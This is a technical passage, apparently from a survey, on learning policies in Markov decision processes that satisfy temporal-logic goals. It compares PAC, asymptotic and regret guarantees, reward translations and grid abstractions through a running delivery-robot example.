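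The gap is serious because T alone cannot give a PAC guarantee. In the earlier pair of buildings, one has a weak floor in the hall and the other has a weak floor in the bay. The best policy in either building reaches its safe place within one step, so T = 1 is a correct bound for both, however rarely the weak floor gives way. Knowing T therefore doesn't help the learner work out which floor is weak, and no learner can have a PAC guarantee for this pair without further information. Perez and colleagues are right that the guarantee needs the graph, even though Fu and Topcu do not list it as an input.

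Knowing the graph is not enough by itself either. Suppose pushing the sticking door on one side leads to the hall with probability 0.6p and to the stairwell with probability 0.4p, and pushing on the other side reverses these probabilities. Both versions of the building then have the same graph. If p is tiny, the learner cannot find the better side in a fixed number of samples, and for ε below 0.1 no policy is good enough in both versions.

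Knowing both the graph and T makes the problem much easier. The learner can compute the accepting end components from the graph, as a planner would, and then only has to learn how to reach them within T steps. A floor plan or a mechanical design may supply the graph, but the graph has to be exact. The learner may accept an unsafe loop if the graph leaves out a possible fall, or reject the only loop that would have met the goal if the graph includes a fall that can't happen.

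### How long any policy takes to repeat itself

Perez and colleagues replace the graph with a stronger condition on time. The ε-recurrence time of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state is the smallest T for which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T makes at least two visits to every state of the end component where it settles. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest value over all such policies.

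This condition is sufficient because it includes bad policies. A robot that stays on a weak floor takes 1/p steps on average to fall, so for ε = 0.05 the recurrence time is at least about 3/p. A user who supplies an upper bound on the recurrence time therefore also rules out extremely small values of p.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, resembles that of Fu and Topcu, but it marks state-action pairs as known rather than whole states. A pair becomes known after k tries, where

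k = ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²), with ε′ = ε/(|S|·T) and δ′ = δ/(|S|·|A|).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the product. The learner treats every unknown pair as leading to success, follows the best policy for T steps, updates its model and repeats. It stops when everything its current policy can reach within T steps is known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sample bound is |S|³·|A|·T³/ε⁴.

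Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a grid where the agent had to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula sets k, the number of tries per state-action pair, at about 71 million. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, although the guarantee was only that a policy would be within 0.3 of the best with 90 per cent confidence. They suggest that k may be larger than necessary, and in a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

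Someone who knows p_min but not the recurrence time can use their bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the robot's five reachable product states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives a T of about 3.7 million steps, while the true value is about 60. The sample bound grows with T³, so using the converted value multiplies the bound by more than 10^14. Knowing T directly therefore helps a great deal, but knowing how long successful deliveries take is not enough to determine it. The value of 60 comes from a pointless policy that repeatedly creeps across the landing and turns back at the hall until the robot falls.

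### The distance to a labelled target

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) proposed a quantity that is easier to estimate, the expected conditional distance. This is the average number of steps that a run takes to reach the target, counting only runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to games and shows how a bound L on this distance leads to a deadline. If the learner ignores successes that take longer than

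H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps, the probability of success changes by at most ε/2. This follows from Markov's inequality, which says that at most a fraction L/H of the successful runs can take longer than H steps. The learner can then run any PAC algorithm for finite-horizon goals with deadline H and tolerance ε/2.

Under the robot's best policy, a run that reaches the hall takes 4 steps on average. For ε = 0.05 this gives H = 200, although a deadline of 6 steps would bring the best probability within 0.025 of its limit. The formula is conservative because it uses only the average, so it has to cover the worst distribution with that average, in which a few runs arrive very late.

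An operator might estimate L by asking how long a competent run takes, without considering bad policies. That estimate is enough when the target is labelled, as in "eventually reach the hall", because ignoring late arrivals can only understate how good a policy is. For the robot's full goal, the target is an accepting end component, and the learner can't tell which states belong to one without the graph or something that reveals it.

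The altered building, where *deliver* causes a fall once in a million attempts, makes the difference visible. The times below use ε = 0.05.

| What the user supplies | Original building | Building with the hidden fall |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest transition probability | 0.1 | one in a million |
| Mixing time of the best policy | 8 steps | 0 steps |
| Recurrence time over all policies | about 60 steps | about 5.3 million steps |
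| Average distance to the hall | 4 steps | 4 steps |

The mixing time drops to 0 because the altered building has no accepting end component, so every policy has value 0 from the start. An upper bound of 8 steps on the mixing time is therefore correct for both buildings, as is a distance of 4, and the learner can't detect the fall from either number. It can from a correct bound on p_min or on the recurrence time, but it then needs vastly more samples in the altered building.

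### Guessing the minimum probability in stages

An operator who knows none of these numbers can still have an asymptotic guarantee. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it sets the guess for p_min, the tolerance and the allowed failure probability all to 1/2^k, and then does the following:

1. It runs a number of simulations, N_k, from the initial state. At each step it takes a random action with probability μ and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage. A simulation ends when it reaches the target or appears stuck in a set that passes the end-component test for the current guess.
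2. It collapses the end components and computes new upper and lower bounds on all values. It starts these from scratch so that errors from earlier stages do not persist.
3. It outputs a policy that is optimal in the model learned so far.

Early stages may certify false end components. The exit in the earlier example, which has probability 0.005, could easily go unobserved while the guess is 1/16 or 1/32. From stage 8 on, the guess is at most 1/256, which is below 0.005, so the test requires enough tries to find the exit with high probability.

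The proof that the policies eventually become optimal has three steps, which the original building illustrates. First, the guess falls to 1/16 in stage 4, below the true p_min of 0.1. From then on, if N_k is large enough, the policy of stage k is within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

Second, only finitely many policies choose a fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Here *slow* gives 0.8 and *fast* gives 0.7, so once the tolerance is below 0.1, which also happens in stage 4, a near-optimal policy must be exactly optimal.

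Third, the allowed failure probabilities have a finite sum. From stage 4 on they are 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 1/8. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. So with probability 1, only finitely many stages output a suboptimal policy, and every later policy is optimal. This is stronger than an ordinary asymptotic guarantee, which requires only that the policies' values converge to the best one.

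The operator, however, never learns which stage was the last bad one. If the building may contain a one-in-a-million fall, the guess is not low enough until stage 20, and an even rarer fall would push this back further. Palasamudram and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the gap between policies,

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator that the probabilities of any one action need. For five states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 10^−29. The tolerance doesn't fall below this until stage 97, compared with stage 4 for the true gap of 0.1. Computing the bound also requires D, which the learner does not know.

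### What the stages cost, and what the benchmarks test

For the proof to work, the simulations have to visit even the least likely transition many times. Palasamudram and colleagues bound the probability that a single simulation does so from below by

(μ · p_k / |A|)^|S|,

where p_k is the current guess. This covers the case where the transition lies at the end of a path through every state, and each step on the path requires a random choice of the right action followed by the least likely result. For five states, two actions and purely random exploration (μ = 1), the bound in stage 4 is about 3 × 10^−8. For 272 states, the size of the second-smallest benchmark in their experiments, it is about 10^−246 in stage 2, again with two actions. A learner that relied on this bound would need about 10^246 simulations to expect a single visit.

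They call the resulting N_k "astronomically large" and in the experiments use a much smaller value that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. They also replace the check for being stuck with a heuristic that ends a run when it has found no new state for |S|² steps. The experiments therefore test a modified version of the algorithm, to which the proof doesn't apply.

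The tests used nine models from a standard benchmark collection for verification tools, with ten trials each. The policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2 and an average of 2.3. Palasamudram and colleagues discuss the bounds for one model, a version of the dining philosophers problem, in which the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The learner had a good policy long before it could have proved it was good. In stage 2 it was still assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least one quarter.

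The speed is encouraging, but some models are harder tests than others. In six of them the best policy reaches the target with probability 1, and in one, Zeroconf, the best probability is reported as 0.00, so there was almost nothing to learn. The policy took longest to settle on Pacman, where it needed seven stages and the best probability is 0.55. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million. On the largest model, the learner found an optimal policy after seeing only 3.9 per cent of the 27,766 states, which suggests that worst-case visit probabilities are a poor guide to models where the target is easy to reach. No finite experiment can confirm that the policies stay optimal forever, and these models do not include a rare disaster designed to appear late.

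### Regret guarantees

Majumdar and colleagues measure the learner's loss during learning. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is the sum of v* − v_k over those episodes. A learner is "regret-free" if its regret divided by K goes to 0. Their algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to √K, so halving the average loss takes about four times as many episodes. They calculate that an adapted version of an earlier algorithm would have regret of order K^(2/3), so halving its average loss would take about eight times as many.

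The algorithm starts from goals of the form "reach the target and avoid the bad states before then". In each episode, it replaces every transition probability with an interval that fits the data and chooses the policy that would be best if the true probabilities were as favourable as the intervals allow. It follows this policy until a deadline it sets for the episode. The proof shows that the number of episodes that run past their deadline and the total loss from the other episodes both grow more slowly than K. For general LTL goals, the learner first has to find the graph, and Majumdar and colleagues use a known lower bound on p_min to do this.

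They argue that asymptotic guarantees give no insight into performance during learning, whereas a user can tell from their bound when the average loss is small enough to stop. Palasamudram and colleagues reply that regret-free guarantees are "significantly weaker" because they permit infinitely many suboptimal policies.

The reply is correct about the limit. A learner could use a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. In the robot's building, its average loss over the first 10,000 episodes would be 0.008. It would be regret-free, but it would never stop using worthless policies. Conversely, if the values of a learner's policies converge to the best value, its average loss goes to 0, so every learner with an asymptotic guarantee is also regret-free.

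But this comparison leaves out the rate, which an operator needs to decide when to stop. An asymptotic guarantee allows any number of bad episodes at the start, whereas a computable regret bound limits them. Such a bound requires extra knowledge, in this case p_min. If it held in every environment without that knowledge, the operator could get a PAC guarantee by picking one of the first K policies at random, but the impossibility theorem rules out such a guarantee. The staged algorithm doesn't need p_min and gives a stronger guarantee than the regret bound about the distant future, but a weaker one about the first K episodes.

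Even then, a small average loss does not guarantee that the latest policy has a small loss. If the average loss is 0.005, up to one policy in ten could have a loss of 0.05. Majumdar and colleagues report that their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC in a grid world with reach-and-avoid goals.

### Intervals that may turn out to be empty promises

Instead of choosing ε in advance, an operator with a fixed budget can ask for the best guarantee that the data support. Yang and colleagues put the algorithm of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger in this category. It runs for a given time and returns a policy and an ε. The ε may be 1, a bound that holds for any policy. This should happen in the sticking-door problem if the door never moves, because every value between 0 and 1 is then consistent with the data.

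Yang and colleagues list this approach separately from those that use extra knowledge, but Perez and colleagues and Palasamudram and colleagues note that the algorithm still needs p_min. The flexible ε protects against having too few samples, but not against an incorrect p_min. If the end-component test wrongly certifies a set that has an undetected exit to the target, the upper bound on the set's value drops to 0, and the interval may be narrow yet exclude the true value.

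For a reachability goal with a labelled target, the lower end of the interval is more robust. It is based only on successes along transitions the learner has seen, minus the sampling margin, so it does not depend on certifying any end component. After 10,000 tries of *fast*, the operator can claim that it reaches the hall with probability at least 0.684, without knowing p_min. The claim that no other policy does much better still depends on the upper end. For "always not stairwell", the learner cannot establish even the lower end without extra knowledge, because it would have to show that a fall it has never seen cannot happen.

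## Turning the goal into rewards without knowing the model

Most systems that learn to satisfy temporal-logic goals convert the goal into rewards and apply a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, rather than computing bounds on satisfaction probabilities. Q-learning keeps one value for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the value of the latest pair towards the reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. It does not store a transition model. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms with asymptotic and PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

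However, these guarantees are about rewards. They apply to the goal only if the policy that earns the most reward is also the most likely to satisfy the goal. For a given γ, whether this holds depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### A slow route and a shortcut

Suppose the robot has to "eventually reach the hall" and gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. It can keep pushing a stuck door that opens with probability 1/500 on each push, or take a five-step shortcut that leads to the hall 60 per cent of the time and to the stairwell otherwise. The goal has no deadline, so the best policy is to keep pushing, which succeeds with probability 1.

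A reward that arrives after k steps counts as γ^k. Pushing is therefore worth pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and the shortcut is worth 0.6 · γ^5.

| Chance per push | Discount | Value of pushing | Value of the shortcut | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/500 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.57 | shortcut |
| 1/500 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.60 | push |
| 1/5,000 | 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.60 | shortcut |

More training does not correct the wrong choices, because the shortcut is the best policy for those rewards. The discount γ has to exceed about 0.9986 for the first door and 0.99987 for the second. In general, 1 − γ must be below roughly two thirds of p.

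The guarantee depends on knowing a lower bound on p. An operator who knows that p is at least 1/5,000 can safely set γ to 0.9999, but without such a bound, no γ below 1 is safe.

### Why better rewards do not help

Alur and colleagues proved that replacing the robot's arrival-only reward with a more sophisticated scheme does not solve the problem. They give a set of states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward machine fails on a reachability goal. For any machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is optimal for the rewards but not for the goal.

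In a robot version of the proof, a robot in the bay can either take a ramp to the hall or enter a waiting room.

1. Suppose first that the ramp always works and the waiting room has no exit. The rewards must then favour the ramp by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now give the waiting room an exit to the hall that opens so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still inside after t steps. Also let the ramp fail occasionally and lead to the stairwell. These changes barely affect the rewards from the first t steps, so the ramp still earns more. But the waiting room now leads to the hall with probability 1, and the ramp does not.

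For example, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, a ramp that works 99 per cent of the time is worth 0.98, while a waiting room that opens once in 10,000 steps is worth about 0.01.

A planner with access to the graph could reward the robot for entering a waiting room that has an exit. A reward machine that has to work for all transition probabilities cannot, because the same room may be a dead end under other probabilities. The proof doesn't rely on the machine's memory being finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues say that the proof adapts easily to safety goals.

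Average rewards avoid this difficulty. If the robot earns 1 for every step after it reaches the hall, its long-run average reward is 1 if it ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it never does. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability. The same idea works for safety goals.

It fails for "infinitely often b", at least for a single machine that reads only propositions and must work in every environment. In a long stretch without b, a finite machine ends up in a cycle with a fixed average reward, which must be lower than the average for a run where b is always true. One policy might make b true rarely but infinitely often, while another has a 0.99 chance of making b true at every step and a 0.01 chance of never making it true. If the gaps between occurrences of b under the first policy are long enough, it earns almost as little as a run without b. The second policy then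 earns more, even though only the first meets the goal with certainty. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for particular states and actions could do better.

A reduction can change the environment as well as the rewards. In a step-wise sampling-based reduction, the learner trains in a modified environment where each step uses at most one step of the real one, so it can simulate the modified environment without knowing any transition probabilities. Examples include the product of the real environment with an automaton, and a product with extra random jumps to a new state. Such a reduction is robust if policies that are close enough to optimal in the modified environment are also near-optimal in the real one.

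No robust step-wise reduction turns every safety goal into discounted rewards. Under such a reduction, a tiny change in the real transition probabilities would cause at most an equally tiny change in the modified environment, where discounting ensures that it has little effect on the rewards. A policy that is optimal after the change would then have to be near-optimal before it, which is false for safety goals in general. The result does not rule out reductions that may take any number of real steps for each step in the modified environment.

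### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) takes the rewards directly from a Rabin automaton. The learner gets a positive reward in states that a run must visit infinitely often and a penalty in states that it may visit only finitely often. According to their theorem, if some policy meets the goal with probability 1, the learner will find such a policy when the discount factor and penalty are large enough. The theorem doesn't specify how large either must be.

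It also does not cover the robot in the original building, where the best satisfaction probability is 0.8. A large penalty does harm there. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each visit to the depot and a penalty of w for each step in the stairwell. Shuttling between the hall and the depot yields an average reward of about 0.47 per step. With γ close to 1, setting out is better than waiting only if 0.8 × 0.47 exceeds 0.2 × w, which means w must be below about 1.9. With a larger penalty, the robot waits in the bay forever and its satisfaction probability is 0. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that their method finds reasonable strategies in such cases, based on tests in a grid world and a traffic network.

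*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method can fail even when some policy succeeds with probability 1. One cause is an automaton with several Rabin pairs, each with its own required and forbidden states. A small example supports this objection, although it contradicts the theorem.

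Suppose a lift takes the robot to the east or west wing with equal probability. The goal is "visit the depot infinitely often, or eventually stay parked forever". The east wing has only a depot and the west wing has only a parking bay, so a policy that keeps visiting the depot in the east wing and parks forever in the west wing always succeeds. Sadigh and colleagues train one policy for each Rabin pair. Under the depot rewards, the robot receives no reward or penalty in the west wing, so a policy that never parks is still optimal. Under the parking rewards, the robot receives the same penalty at every step in the east wing whatever it does, so the rewards give it no incentive to visit the depot. Each policy may therefore succeed only half the time. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) likewise describes the Rabin translation as a failed attempt.

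### A parameter close to one

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton has no forbidden states and accepts any run that visits accepting states infinitely often, so the learner needs no penalties. To express "eventually always p", the automaton requires a guess about when p will start to hold forever. The learner makes this guess as an extra action, and after a wrong guess the run can no longer succeed.

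The next step replaces the goal of visiting accepting states infinitely often with a reachability goal. Each visit to an accepting state ends the run successfully with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1. A run that keeps visiting accepting states therefore ends successfully with probability 1. According to a summary by Alur and colleagues, every MDP has a threshold above which any λ preserves optimality, but the threshold depends on the transition probabilities.

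The learner can prefer the wrong option because a run can end successfully before it would have failed. Suppose the robot can use a depot where it falls once in a million visits, or take a risky route that leads to a perfectly safe depot with probability 0.6. The first option has a true satisfaction probability of 0, but with λ = 0.99 the run ends successfully before a fall with probability 0.9999, so the learner prefers it. The learner prefers the route to the safe depot only if 1 − λ is below about 1.5 in a million.

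With such a λ, the robot visits the depot about 670,000 times on average before it gets any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that the rewards come very late and that learning requires long episodes. Their revised scheme is equivalent to discounted rewards with a biased discount, which, according to Alur and colleagues, applies only to the steps that earn a reward. The revised scheme makes rewards less sparse, but its guarantee is similar and its threshold still depends on the model.

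Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In an accepting state, the learner receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In any other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that the value of every policy approaches the policy's probability of satisfying the goal as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0.

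The experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. If a robot returns to an accepting state forever, with n other steps between visits, the value of its policy is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γ^n).

| Steps between visits | Learned value | True satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1 |

A policy that always meets the goal but takes 1,000 steps per round would therefore rank below a quick one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

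Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that there is a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy for the rewards is optimal for the goal. Their proof uses the smallest nonzero gap between any two policies' satisfaction probabilities. If γ is large enough that every policy's value is within half this gap of its satisfaction probability, a policy less likely to satisfy the goal cannot have the higher value. But a learner would need to know a great deal about the model to know the size of the gap and how quickly the values converge.

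The two chosen discounts worked in their tests, which used grids of 20 cells. In the first test, episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and after 100,000 episodes the learner estimated two satisfaction probabilities, both actually 0.8, as 0.79 and 0.81. Distances in such a grid are short, so these tests give little reason to trust the same discounts in a building where a round takes thousands of steps. Shao still lists two practical problems with methods that guarantee optimality: it is unclear how to choose the key parameters, and the methods need very many samples.

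### Changing the goal instead

Another approach changes the meaning of the goal. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random. If "eventually hall" expires with probability 0.01 per step, its value is the probability of reaching the hall before the operator expires. For the first sticking door, this gives essentially the same values as a discount of 0.99, about 0.17 for pushing and 0.57 for the shortcut.

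The learner again picks the shortcut, but this is now correct because the stated goal includes some urgency. The expiry rate is part of the specification, so the user can choose it without knowing the model. The same is true of the discount factors in discounted LTL. For formulas that use a single discount factor throughout, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* also gives a translation into a finite reward machine, so ordinary discounted algorithms can learn them.

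These guarantees hold, but they don't cover the probability of satisfying the original LTL goal. If the door gave way once in 50 pushes instead of once in 500, pushing would score higher at the same expiry rate, 0.66 against 0.57. A user who wants the robot to reach the hall however long it takes therefore still needs to know how often the door gives way.

### Average rewards with memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), by Le, Wagner and colleagues, answers the question that Alur and colleagues left open about average rewards. It translates every LTL goal into an average-reward machine that preserves optimality. The translation needs no parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, which covers only a single machine that reads propositions and must work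 in every environment. The new machine depends on the states and actions of its environment.

A machine that reads states and actions can record which transitions have occurred and give a reward of 1 for every step along a loop that meets the goal as far as the observed transitions show. In the original building, it would reward the robot for every *deliver* in the hall and every *leave* in the depot, so a slow loop would receive as much reward as a fast one. If the robot fell during a delivery, the rewards would stop permanently. In the building with the hidden fall, this eventually happens with probability 1, so the long-run average reward is 0, which is the correct value.

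The memory can be large. With eight state-action pairs and five conceivable next states for each pair, there are 2^40 different sets of observed transitions, although any single run passes through at most 41 of them.

Average rewards are also harder to learn than discounted ones. Le and colleagues say users can apply off-the-shelf average-reward algorithms, but Alur and colleagues note that the convergence proofs for average-reward versions of Q-learning rely on assumptions about the MDP. Average rewards are also not robust to small errors in the transition probabilities. Le and colleagues therefore give their own algorithm, which learns optimal policies in the limit. Together with the translation, it provides an asymptotic guarantee for all LTL goals, but no bound on how long learning takes.

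### Q-learning without a discount

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, drop the rewards and the discount altogether. Their algorithm, Quasar, learns the probability of reaching the target directly. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other terminal states, where the run ends in failure, at 0. All other values start at 0. After taking action a in state s, it updates

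Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (best value in the next state − Q(s, a)),

where the step size α shrinks as the learner repeats the action.

Discounted Q-learning converges because each exact update of all the values multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. This argument fails without a discount. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that Q-learning can then get stuck at a false solution, as value iteration does when it starts from 1.

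Chang and Bansal replace the discount with the expected time to termination. Let T(s) be the longest expected time from state s until the run ends, over all policies. They divide the error at each state by T(s) and take the largest result as the weighted error. Each step takes one unit of time, so the average of T over the possible next states is at most T(s) − 1. Each exact update therefore multiplies the weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest value of T(s).

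For the sticking door with p = 1/500, T_max is 500 and the factor is 0.998. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 2,300 rounds of exact updates, or about 23,000 with p = 1/5,000. A slower door makes learning slower, but unlike a fixed discount, it does not change which policy is best. The learner does not need to know T_max. The proof shows that the random errors from using single samples average out, provided the learner keeps trying every action. With probability 1, the policy that picks the action with the highest value is exactly optimal from some point on.

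Quasar also needs less memory, because it stores one value and one counter for each state-action pair instead of estimates for all possible transitions.

### Does collapsing end components bring the model back?

The proof assumes that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so T(s) is finite everywhere. The sticking door satisfies this assumption, but the original building does not, because the robot can *wait* in the bay forever. Even if the values were perfect, *wait* and *go* would have the same value there.

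Chang and Bansal respond that collapsing the end components turns every MDP into one that satisfies the assumption. But a learner without the graph has to find those components with the end-component test, which needs p_min or successive guesses at it. Collapsing therefore reintroduces the need for the graph, though not for the numerical probabilities. Chang and Bansal leave learning in arbitrary MDPs to future work.

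Some systems satisfy the assumption by design, for instance if a battery eventually runs out and ends every run. Adding an artificial timeout to satisfy it would recreate the original problem, because ending the run in failure with probability 1/1,000 at each step has the same effect as a discount of 0.999.

For a full LTL goal, the learner also lacks a labelled target. The random endings with probability 1 − λ would provide one, but they would reintroduce the unknown threshold. They also would not remove end components that have no accepting states, such as waiting in the bay.

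Chang and Bansal tested Quasar on the same nine models as Palasamudram and colleagues, with five random seeds and a limit of 36 hours. The version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards came within 0.01 of the correct value on all nine. The staged algorithm did so on only two, where it needed 28 million and 930 million samples, compared with 5 million and 7 million for Quasar.

However, most of these models are as easy for Quasar as they were for the staged algorithm. For the six where the best probability is 1, Chang and Bansal explain Quasar's speed with a theorem that applies when every terminal state the learner can reach is a target. In that case, every policy succeeds with probability 1 under the no-end-component assumption. On Zeroconf, the correct value and the reported error are both 0.00002, so a learner that left its estimate at 0 would have the same error.

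That leaves Pacman and CSMA, whose best probabilities are 0.55 and 0.5. Quasar needed about 10,000 samples on Pacman and about 10 million on CSMA. Both models contain end components, which Chang and Bansal collapsed before training. The comparison also measures errors in the value estimate, not the quality of the learned policies. For the staged algorithm, the estimate is the midpoint of its bounds.

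An asymptotic guarantee does not ensure an accurate estimate after a finite run. The version of Quasar that updates after each step has the same guarantee as the version with backward replay. Yet on a model where the target is 76 steps away, the estimate from the version that updates after each step was still 0 after 280 million samples, although the correct value is 1 and every episode reached the target.

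### How a low discount shows up in training

Most systems still use a discount, and the reward curve does not show when it is too low. In the sticking-door example with γ = 0.99, the reward rises and levels off, and different random seeds lead to the same policy. But the success rate stays at 0.6, even with further training.

A more specific sign is that the learner switches to a slower, safer policy when γ goes up, as it does here between 0.99 and 0.999. Another is that learned values far from the goal are almost zero, so the actions there have nearly equal values. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004. A policy's success rate may also be much higher than its learned value. Pushing the door has a learned value of 0.17, but it always works if the episode is long enough.

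Training at several discounts is therefore a useful check, but agreement between the results is only weak evidence that the learned policy is right. For the door that gives way once in 5,000 pushes, discounts of 0.99 and 0.999 both lead to the shortcut. Even an evaluation without a discount can miss the problem if its episodes are short. If each test stops after 100 steps, pushing the faster door succeeds only 18 per cent of the time, so the shortcut still looks better.

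## Continuous states and learned features in place of a finite state space

Every guarantee so far has assumed a finite state space, even when the learner was not given transition probabilities. With finitely many states, a planner can search a graph for end components, and a learner can count its visits to each state and bound its sampling error. Finiteness also ensures that an optimal policy exists and needs only finite memory, and it allows value iteration to store one number per state.

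Now suppose the robot measures its position on the landing as a real number, and each move misses its aim by a random, normally distributed distance. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same position, so no visit count rises above one. With a single try, the Hoeffding margin used earlier is 1.63 for an allowed error of 0.01, which is useless because probabilities only range from 0 to 1. The graph is no longer useful either, because normal noise can carry the robot anywhere on the landing in one step, with a probability that shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. There is no positive p_min, so the end-component test never finishes.

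There may also be no best policy. Suppose the robot can charge its battery for any number of steps, and after n steps it crosses the landing safely with probability 1 − 1/n. Another step of charging always raises this probability, but a robot that charges forever never crosses. The proof for the staged algorithm relied on a gap between the best policy and the next best, which doesn't exist here. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi and Soudjani, 2020) leaves open whether a best policy exists for the systems it studies, though near-optimal policies always exist.

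A neural network avoids the counting problem by sharing what it learns between similar states, but this undermines the convergence proofs. Unlike in a table, updating one state's value in a network also changes the values of all the others, so a correction on the landing can make the estimate for the hall less accurate. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) notes that most algorithms with non-linear function approximation have no convergence guarantee.

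### A grid with an error bound

The simplest remedy is to make the list finite again. The user cuts the state space into cells, picks a representative point in each, and treats every state in a cell as if it were that point. The error depends on how quickly the dynamics change from place to place. The transition probabilities have Lipschitz constant H if the next-state distributions of any two states a distance d apart differ by at most H · d in total. Each step on the grid then adds an error of at most H times the cell diameter δ, and over T steps the satisfaction probability of a fixed policy changes by at most

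ε = T · δ · H.

Lavaei and colleagues credit this theorem to Soudjani and Abate (2013) and write it with a fourth factor, the size of the region that the goal concerns. That factor is necessary if H limits the change in density at each next state, but not if H limits the total change over all next states. The errors they report for their experiments match the bound without the factor. The best satisfaction probabilities on the grid and in the real system can differ by 2ε.

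For T = 100, H = 2 and ε = 0.05, δ must be at most 0.00025. If the state is a single number between 0 and 1, this requires 4,000 cells. In n dimensions, a cell's diameter is its diagonal, so each side must be shorter by a factor of √n.

| Dimensions | Cells per dimension | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | about 5,700 | 32 million |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4.1 × 10^15 |
| 7 | about 10,600 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

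A simulator producing a million samples per second would take 130 years to visit each four-dimensional cell once. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of cells by 16.

The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities for this, but it does need an upper bound on H. For a linear system with normal noise, Lavaei and colleagues compute one from limits on the coefficients and on the size of the noise. They also suggest estimating H from sample runs. Those runs can miss a place where the dynamics change abruptly, such as the edge of a wet patch on the floor, so a guarantee based on the estimate has the same weakness as one based on a guessed p_min.

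Cells must also line up with the labelled regions, because a cell that straddles the edge of the stairwell has no single correct label. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) replaces the safe set with an approximation and adds a separate error term for the difference.

Lavaei and colleagues tested the method on a heater that must keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps. They trained Q-learning for a million episodes on each grid and compared its estimate with the best probability on that grid.

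| Cell width (degrees) | Cells | Error bound | Learned estimate | Best on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1.23 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.47 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.94 | 0.973 | 0.974 |

At cell widths of 0.05 degrees or more, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, even in one dimension and over ten steps. The best probability that any policy can achieve on the grid barely changes as the cells grow twentyfold, so the bound is probably far too loose here. The learned estimates do not improve on finer grids, because the same number of episodes is spread over more cells. At a width of 0.1 degrees, the learned estimate is higher than the best achievable probability on that grid, so it is not a safe lower bound.

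### What can rescue a long horizon

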